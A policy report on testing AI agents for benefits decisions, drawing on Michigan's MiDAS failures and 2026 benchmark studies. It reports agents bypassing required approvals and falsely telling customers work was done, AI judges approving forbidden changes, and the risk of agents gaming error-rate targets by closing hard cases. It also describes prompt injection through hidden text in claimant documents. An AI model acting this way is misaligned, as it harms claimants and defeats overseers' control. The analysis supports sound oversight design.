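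The calculation is valid only if auditors can recognise errors. Michigan's auditors would have needed weekly pay records to do so, because the agency's own investigators drew wrong conclusions from the averaged wages.

Tools that flag payment errors need an audit of the cases they do not flag. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and staff confirm errors in 700 of them. Reviewers then check 300 of the other 9,000 at random and find errors in 18, or 6%. That rate implies that the tool missed about 540 errors and caught only 56% of the total. With a sample of 300, the number missed could be anywhere from about 300 to 800. Neither Michigan nor Nevada has published even a rough range like this for its tool.

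A sample that is large enough overall can still be too small for particular groups. If 5% of applicants need an interpreter, 300 random cases will include about 15 of them. Even if the software decides all 15 correctly, that result is consistent with an error rate as high as 18%, so an agency that wants to know how the software treats these applicants has to deliberately sample more of their cases.

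### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents and found none that met its criteria for government use. Under those criteria, a benchmark must link tasks into a process, since a mistake in reading a payslip carries over into the benefit calculation. The tasks must also be realistic and reflect work that governments actually do, and the results must include figures for cost and for fairness between groups. Agencies may still be tempted to rely on benchmarks because they are cheaper than pilots and put no claimants at risk.

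Of the papers, 1.9% reported fairness, 20.7% reported cost, and just one reported both, which largely explains why no benchmark met every criterion. The shortage of relevant tasks matters more to a benefits office. Only eight benchmarks tested a linked process specific to the public sector, and they covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security.

The review used a language model to classify the papers, and the researchers checked a sample of 54 by hand. They argue that the model's mistakes do not undermine their conclusion because it generally rated papers more generously than they did. That was true for linked processes and realism, but the model counted fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the researchers did (15% versus 24%), so it may have missed some.

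*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could direct people to the right help among 3,971 services in Indiana. In 240 conversations with simulated users, the best of seven models chose the right services 67.5% of the time. That model scored 85% with cooperative users but only 42% when users plainly contradicted themselves, for example by saying they were both free and busy on Thursday morning. Stronger models now exist and would probably do better. The benchmark's more lasting contribution is to test agents on the kind of confused and impatient people that benefits offices meet every day.

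*Read and Ignore* (2026), which tests agents on public-service tasks, warns that its benchmark does not certify a model and that rankings change considerably with the setting. But field evidence is scarce. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), a review of research on AI agents for social good, counted 36 conceptual papers, 30 simulations and five field studies. An agency can use benchmarks to choose which products to shadow test, but it still has to run the test.

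### The case against testing on claimants

People who apply for food aid or unemployment pay are usually short of money and cannot take their application to another office. Amsterdam's Participation Council thought this was reason enough not to run the experiment. The objection is serious for a live pilot, in which a wrong flag can send an investigator to someone's home, but weak for a shadow test, which changes nothing for the applicant.

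An agency can reduce the risk by telling recipients about the trial, continuing to pay them while staff check a flag, and asking an ethics committee to review the plan, as the UK guidance recommends. It can also let recipients choose the ordinary process. If the agency then randomly assigns only those who stay in the trial, the comparison remains fair, though the result may not apply to the people who left.

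Skipping a trial usually carries risks too. Arkansas and Michigan each put everyone on a new system at once, which exposed far more people to its faults than a pilot would have. Leaving a struggling office as it is also does harm, as Missouri's jammed phone lines showed. Such failures justify testing tools that could shorten the queue. They are a weaker argument for testing a tool like Smart Check, which at best would have subjected fewer people to needless suspicion. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. If that algorithm made an error, someone would receive an unnecessary letter.

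An agency can test a vendor's AI agent without seeing its code by giving it cases and checking the results, so trade secrets need not prevent a test. The contract must allow this, require the vendor to give notice of updates and let the agency publish its findings. Access to the code matters more when the agency has to find the cause of a failure.

A small county with a few hundred cases a month cannot detect a modest change in its error rate, but it could still audit 30 cases. Amanda Renteria, who runs Code for America, told Axios that states should try systems in small counties before expanding them and watch for sharp drops in the number of people who qualify. Her advice suits a state that can do the analysis for its counties. States can also share the cost, as the Maryland-led group is doing with its document-checking AI.

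A good result in one place may not hold in another. Indiana's system reduced cash welfare enrolment six times as much as Medicaid enrolment in the same counties and under the same contractor, largely because people on cash welfare had to prove their eligibility more often. A faulty renewal system would therefore probably do more damage in a state that renews SNAP every six months than in one that renews every 12. Poorer counties and those that switched first also lost more recipients, so a pilot in a well-off county could make a system look safer than it is.

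SNAP results should apply in other states better than results for unemployment insurance, which leaves more to state law. Even in SNAP, a state relying on another's evidence should find out which model the other state used, how often people had to renew and what happened when they did not reply. It could then run its own shadow test on a few hundred cases before the software affects anyone.

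## Which lessons carry over to AI agents that act on their own?

An agency that has not yet tested an agent has to rely on experience with older systems, mostly software that followed fixed rules. Rystrøm and colleagues warn against carrying conclusions from one type of system to another. Unlike rule-based software, an agent can go wrong through a series of actions that nobody specified in advance, so an agency has to monitor it while it works as well as check the results afterwards. Each cause of past failures may therefore affect agents differently.

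### What an agent can do that MiDAS could not

Unlike MiDAS, an agent with the laid-off worker's file could read her payslips, see that they stop after week five, and write to the employer for weekly figures, and it might also question the identical weekly wages in Khadija Cole's record.

Models now calculate benefits well. On PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, which tests tax and benefit calculations for 100 households, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave exactly the right answer 95.0% of the time as of 30 September 2026. It scored 56.6% on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests advice in 459 situations that people face with SNAP. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on that test, 76.9%. The two tests grade different things, but one likely cause of the gap is that PolicyBench gives the model the household's details, while people asking for help leave many of them out.

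Letting models ask questions helps a great deal. In the analysis Vals AI first published in June, models averaged 28.2% when they had to answer at once and 52.7% when they could question the person first. Web search alone raised the average only to 32.7%, while search and questions together raised it to 58.4%. Models still struggled when the answer depended on a local office's procedures or a recent change in the law.

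An agent can notice a problem and still handle it badly. In Propel's test of SNAP applications, Claude noticed that a phone number had an extra digit, then entered the first ten digits anyway.

### How well do agents follow a written policy?

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 tasks serving customers or employees of businesses such as shops, hotels and insurers. The policies for these tasks run from 945 to 3,684 words, and a typical task takes four to nine actions. An agent passes only if it makes the right changes to the records and no others. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, passed 66.5% of single attempts. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 business tasks with similarly strict marking, and the systems completed between 64% and 84% of them.

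Agents do worse when they have to find the policy themselves. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a banking test with about 700 linked policy documents, on which leading models succeeded about 25% of the time. Giving them the right documents raised the best results to about 40%, so poor searching explains only part of the failure.

Some recorded failures come from faults in the tests. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in one such benchmark. Newer models have come out since these results, and a renewal in which nothing has changed is easier than most of the tasks. But these tests are set in businesses, and the review by Rystrøm and colleagues found no agent benchmark that met its criteria for government use.

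### One wrong rule, one unanswered letter

An agent with a wrong rule in its instructions would apply it widely, as MiDAS did with averaged wages, though it might depart from the rule when a payslip plainly contradicted the result. If the agent misunderstands a correct rule, the mistake may appear only in certain cases, such as self-employed people who share a home. Vals AI found that accuracy fell when a question combined several rules. A misunderstanding like this affects fewer people than MiDAS's error did, but it is harder to find because no line of code contains it and most cases are decided correctly.

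Two states that buy models from different suppliers could still make similar mistakes about the same kinds of applicant. In Vals AI's test, weaker models generally struggled at the same stages of a SNAP case as stronger ones, but did worse. For the same reason, a second model that checked the first would probably miss some of its mistakes.

Missing information is more dangerous with language models than it was with MiDAS. MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud because the agency had written that rule, but language models tend to fill gaps without any such rule. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment claims. In 56% of them, the researchers left out one to four facts that an adjudicator would need, so the right response was to ask for more information.

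Four systems from late 2025 answered these questions with access to the state's laws and guidance. They got 84% to 90% of the complete cases right, but on average recognised only 15% of the incomplete ones as incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

Telling the models to hold back raised GPT 5.2's score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%, but lowered its score on complete ones from 85% to 68%. Afane and colleagues got better results by dividing the work among three agents. One lists every legal requirement, another marks whether the file satisfies each one, and a supervisor reviews the marks and can overturn them. The system decides only if no critical fact is missing, and otherwise lists what is missing. It got 89% of both complete and incomplete cases right.

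It still decides roughly one in nine of the cases it should have held back. Real files are also messier than test questions with facts neatly removed. But the result shows an agency can correct much of this tendency by making the software list which facts are missing.

However an AI agent is designed, the agency using it cannot know why a letter went unanswered. If an agent had posted a well-chosen question to Patti Jo Cahoo's online account, she would probably have missed that too. The agency still has to decide what happens when the deadline passes without a reply.

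### From suspicion to collection

MiDAS could take a case from suspicion to a seized tax refund by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, an employee could have carried out any stage except producing the questionnaire, but the system did not require it. An agent with access to several databases could link such steps together even if nobody had designed it to, so the danger of cases proceeding without human involvement is at least as great with agents.

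Instructions that tell an agent to stop for approval can be weak protection. In *ThinkingBox*, Kundu and Milletari (2026) tested an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B, a relatively small open model, on a request to move a $1,450 hotel booking to a cheaper room. The policy required a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the agent changed the booking without approval, refunded money, closed the ticket and told the customer it was done. A supervisor who checked only whether tickets were closed would have missed the violation.

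After Kundu and Milletari trained the model on other tasks, rewarding it for leaving the records in the correct state, it left this booking alone in all 20 attempts. The number of tasks it completed correctly on every attempt rose from 38 to 107, still only about a fifth of the 507 tasks.

An agent may break a rule because it lacks the information that shows the rule applies. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models on tasks in which company rules forbade an action because of information the agent did not have. The models broke the rule in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. That is unsurprising, but it matters because benefits offices often split information in this way. Michigan took Grant Bauserman's tax refund while his protest was still unanswered, and an agent that could see his debt but not his protest might do the same.

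A safeguard outside the agent is more dependable. A payment system can reject any reduction that lacks an employee's recorded approval, whatever the agent has concluded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested a simple version of this idea on airline and retail tasks. A short rule checked whether each case called for a change in the records and whether the agent had made one. It caught all 11 cases in which an agent had made a forbidden change. Such a rule works only where the agency can say in advance which changes are allowed, but it can usually do that for approvals and appeal deadlines.

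### Reasons that sound right

With agents, the problem shifts from notices that give no reason to notices that give a false one. Claimants know something is missing when they receive no reason, but they may give up if they receive a false one that seems plausible.

Software can catch some cases where the stated reason doesn't support a decision. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) turned California's food aid regulations into logical rules and used them to check, in 50 published appeal cases, whether the reason in a county's notice could justify its decision. In one case, the county had ended benefits for someone living alone on $2,678.41 a month because the income limit was $2,082, and the system accepted the reason. When the researchers reversed the decisions but kept the reasons, the system detected nearly all the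 contradictions.

Those reversed decisions were much cruder than most real errors. The system also takes the facts in the file as true, so it would accept a notice that relied on averaged wages. An agency could use the system to catch notices that cite the wrong rule, but someone would still need to check the payslips.

### Reviewers who defer, and agencies that gain from errors

Human checks like those in Michigan and Los Angeles would be even weaker if the reviewer saw only the file an agent had assembled. Im added automated checks between the agent and the records, but they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. The checks also rejected valid requests, probably because the evidence summary they received left out the order's status and the customer's proof of identity.

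Using another AI model as the reviewer is not dependable either. In Im's test, an AI judge read the transcripts and approved 10 or 11 of the 11 forbidden changes, even when it had the policy. A stronger judge still approved six. The first judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time, so its consistency was a poor guide to its accuracy.

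Afane and colleagues had more success with an AI supervisor. Their system recognised 89% of incomplete cases with the supervisor and 70% without it. The supervisor checked a list of legal requirements one by one, whereas Im's judge gave an overall verdict on a finished conversation. That may explain the difference, although the two studies also used different tasks. A reviewer, whether human or AI, seems more useful when checking specific facts than when approving a completed case.

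Incentives such as Michigan's penalty fund carry over unchanged because they apply to the agency. AI agents could strengthen them, since developers can train an agent directly towards a target. If the target were a low payment error rate, the agent could learn to close difficult cases, so the reward would also have to penalize wrongful refusals.

### Failures that fixed rules did not have

Language models, unlike MiDAS, sometimes treat identical cases differently. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, on 50 pairs of chatbot answers. The model compared each pair ten times, with settings meant to keep its verdicts stable, and gave inconsistent verdicts on 10 of the pairs.

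Agents can also get different results when they repeat the same task. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts but passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. A state should therefore not assume that a more accurate model will treat similar cases more consistently.

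Human decisions vary too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined whether judges released defendants on a personal bond, a promise to return to court. Most judges decided similar cases the same way only 60% to 80% of the time, and different judges agreed about half the time. Some of this variation may be justified, since similar cases are not identical. Still, an agent that sometimes changes its answer may be at least as consistent as the staff it replaces. Ordinary code is more consistent than either at arithmetic, so an agent could read the payslip and leave the multiplication by 2.15 to a fixed formula.

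Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a document for an instruction. Fixed rules mostly avoid this problem. A claimant could use pale text on a scanned letter to instruct the agent to record their income as verified. In an unemployment claim, a former employer can also have a motive to do this, and hidden text in a document it submits could bias the agent against a worker who has never seen that document.

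Rabanser and colleagues list prompt injection among known weaknesses but leave deliberate attacks out of their tests, and Li and colleagues simulate cooperative users. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a document written to deceive it. An agency can limit the damage by checking important figures against a source the uploader does not control, and by keeping the last control that can stop an action outside the agent.

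### Ten thousand renewals

Suppose a state gives an agent 10,000 SNAP renewals a month. For each one, the agent finds the file, reads the documents, asks for anything missing, calculates the income and updates the record. If it gets each of these five steps right 99% of the time, and mistakes at one step don't affect the others, the chance that a whole case is right is:

0.99⁵ = 95.1%

About 490 households a month would get a wrong result.

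Mistakes within a case are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that opens the wrong file will get the later steps wrong too. The total would be 100 wrong cases if all the mistakes fell on the same households and 500 if no household had more than one, so the figure of 490 is close to the worst case for these error rates.

Mistakes that affect many households at once are more worrying. The agent might make almost no mistakes in September, then misread a rule that changes in October and get thousands of cases wrong. A yearly average would hide this, and a test in September would not catch it.

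Mistakes can also fall on the same people repeatedly. With independent errors, about 18% of households would get at least one wrong result in four renewals. If the agent always failed on the same types of case, only 4.9% of households would be affected, but they would get a wrong result every time. Li and colleagues' results suggest that errors do cluster. If Claude Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have passed all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. A failed case would therefore often fail again if rerun, but an agency could identify the difficult types of case and give them to staff.

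The 99% figure is also high. Tasks in that benchmark averaged about six actions, so a 66.5% success rate corresponds to getting each action right about 93.5% of the time. At that accuracy, a five-step renewal process would produce roughly 2,800 wrong renewals a month. Many renewals are simpler than the benchmark's tasks, but a state should measure the agent's accuracy on its own cases before choosing a figure.

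Five minutes of human review for every renewal would take about 830 hours a month, or about six full-time caseworkers. If they caught all 490 errors, each correction would take 1.7 hours of review. If they caught half, each would take 3.4 hours. In the same time, they could spend 50 minutes on each of 1,000 selected cases.

### Which actions could an agent take alone?

Whether an agent should act alone depends on what the action does to the claimant. Rabanser and colleagues exclude the severity of harm from their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and disastrously in the other 1%. For a benefits office, the main considerations are whether it can undo the action, how much a mistake would harm the claimant and how likely someone is to notice. Michigan could not rely on claimants to report mistakes, since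 appeals overturned only about 9% of its unsupported fraud findings.

| Action | Can the agency undo it? | Cost of a mistake to the claimant | Who is likely to notice | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or continue a benefit | Yes, for future payments | An overpayment she may have to repay | Auditors, if they sample approvals | Act alone, with random audits |
| Request documents | Yes, if no penalty follows silence | Time and worry, or the whole benefit if silence closes the case | The claimant, if the message reaches her | Send the request; staff decide what follows silence |
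| Refuse, reduce or end a benefit | Partly, because back pay arrives late | Weeks without money for food or rent | The claimant, if she understands the notice | Prepare the case; staff decide from the original documents |
| Allege fraud | With difficulty | Penalties, lost benefits and a damaged reputation | Often nobody until collection | Gather evidence on both sides; staff investigate and decide |
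| Collect money | The agency can return the money but not undo its effects | Possible eviction or bankruptcy | The claimant, once she has lost the money | Prepare the demand; staff release it after confirming contact and checking for appeals |

The order reflects what the evidence supports, but the law is stricter in places, particularly SNAP's merit-staff rule. An approval that gives a person less than they received before should count as a reduction. Quick audits of approvals would catch an overpayment before the claimant's debt grows.

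A rough calculation shows how much more harm an agent's mistakes can do in fraud findings than in approvals. Suppose the agent is wrong in 1% of cases. If a wrong approval overpays someone by $50 a month and goes unnoticed for six months, the average cost is $3 per approval (1% × $300). If a wrong fraud finding leads to a $10,000 bill and appeals correct 9% of such findings, the average cost is $91 per finding (1% × 91% × $10,000). To bring that down to $3, the agent's error rate on fraud findings would have to fall to about 0.03%. An audit would have to check about 9,000 findings and see no errors to show that it had.

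Agents could have more freedom to take actions that protect the claimant. An agent that finds an unanswered protest could pause collection by itself, because the agency can resume later and the claimant loses nothing in the meantime. A state could therefore let an agent pause collection but not start it.

### Would a human signature only add delay?

Requiring staff to approve every decision may slow benefits without making them more accurate. In Los Angeles, caseworkers accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. Reviewing 10,000 renewals also uses staff who could be answering phones. Daw and colleagues note that many people denied SNAP because of a missed interview or an application error are eligible. They also note that call centres are hard to staff because the work is complicated and much of it requires merit personnel.

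This objection is convincing for approvals. If reviewers had to sign each one, they would spend most of their time on decisions where mistakes usually harm the claimant least, and eligible people would be kept waiting. Random audits could find faulty approvals with far fewer hours of review.

The case for skipping human review to save time is weaker when a decision takes something away. A claimant gains from the delay if the agency keeps paying her while it checks. The time that review takes also limits how many people an agency can accuse. MiDAS made 40,195 fraud findings on its own in 22 months, or about 1,830 a month. At three hours of investigation each, Michigan would have needed about 39 full-time investigators. Needing that many would have given managers a reason to ask why so many people appeared to be committing fraud.

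The cases that Michigan's investigators handled show that a signature alone would not have made those findings accurate. A rule on human review should therefore specify which independent evidence the reviewer must check, such as the records that helped Allegheny County's workers reject wrong scores. In the laid-off worker's case, the reviewer would have to get her weekly pay figures from the employer and hear her explanation before deciding.

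The argument for staff approval of refusals could also weaken as agents improve. A state could test this by running the agent in shadow mode and holding a trial in which staff see its recommendations. If the agent wrongly refused fewer people than staff did, and staff who saw its recommendations did no better than the agent alone, mandatory approval would protect claimants less than its supporters assume. The state would still need an official to answer for the decision, but that official might do more good by investigating appeals than by signing every refusal.
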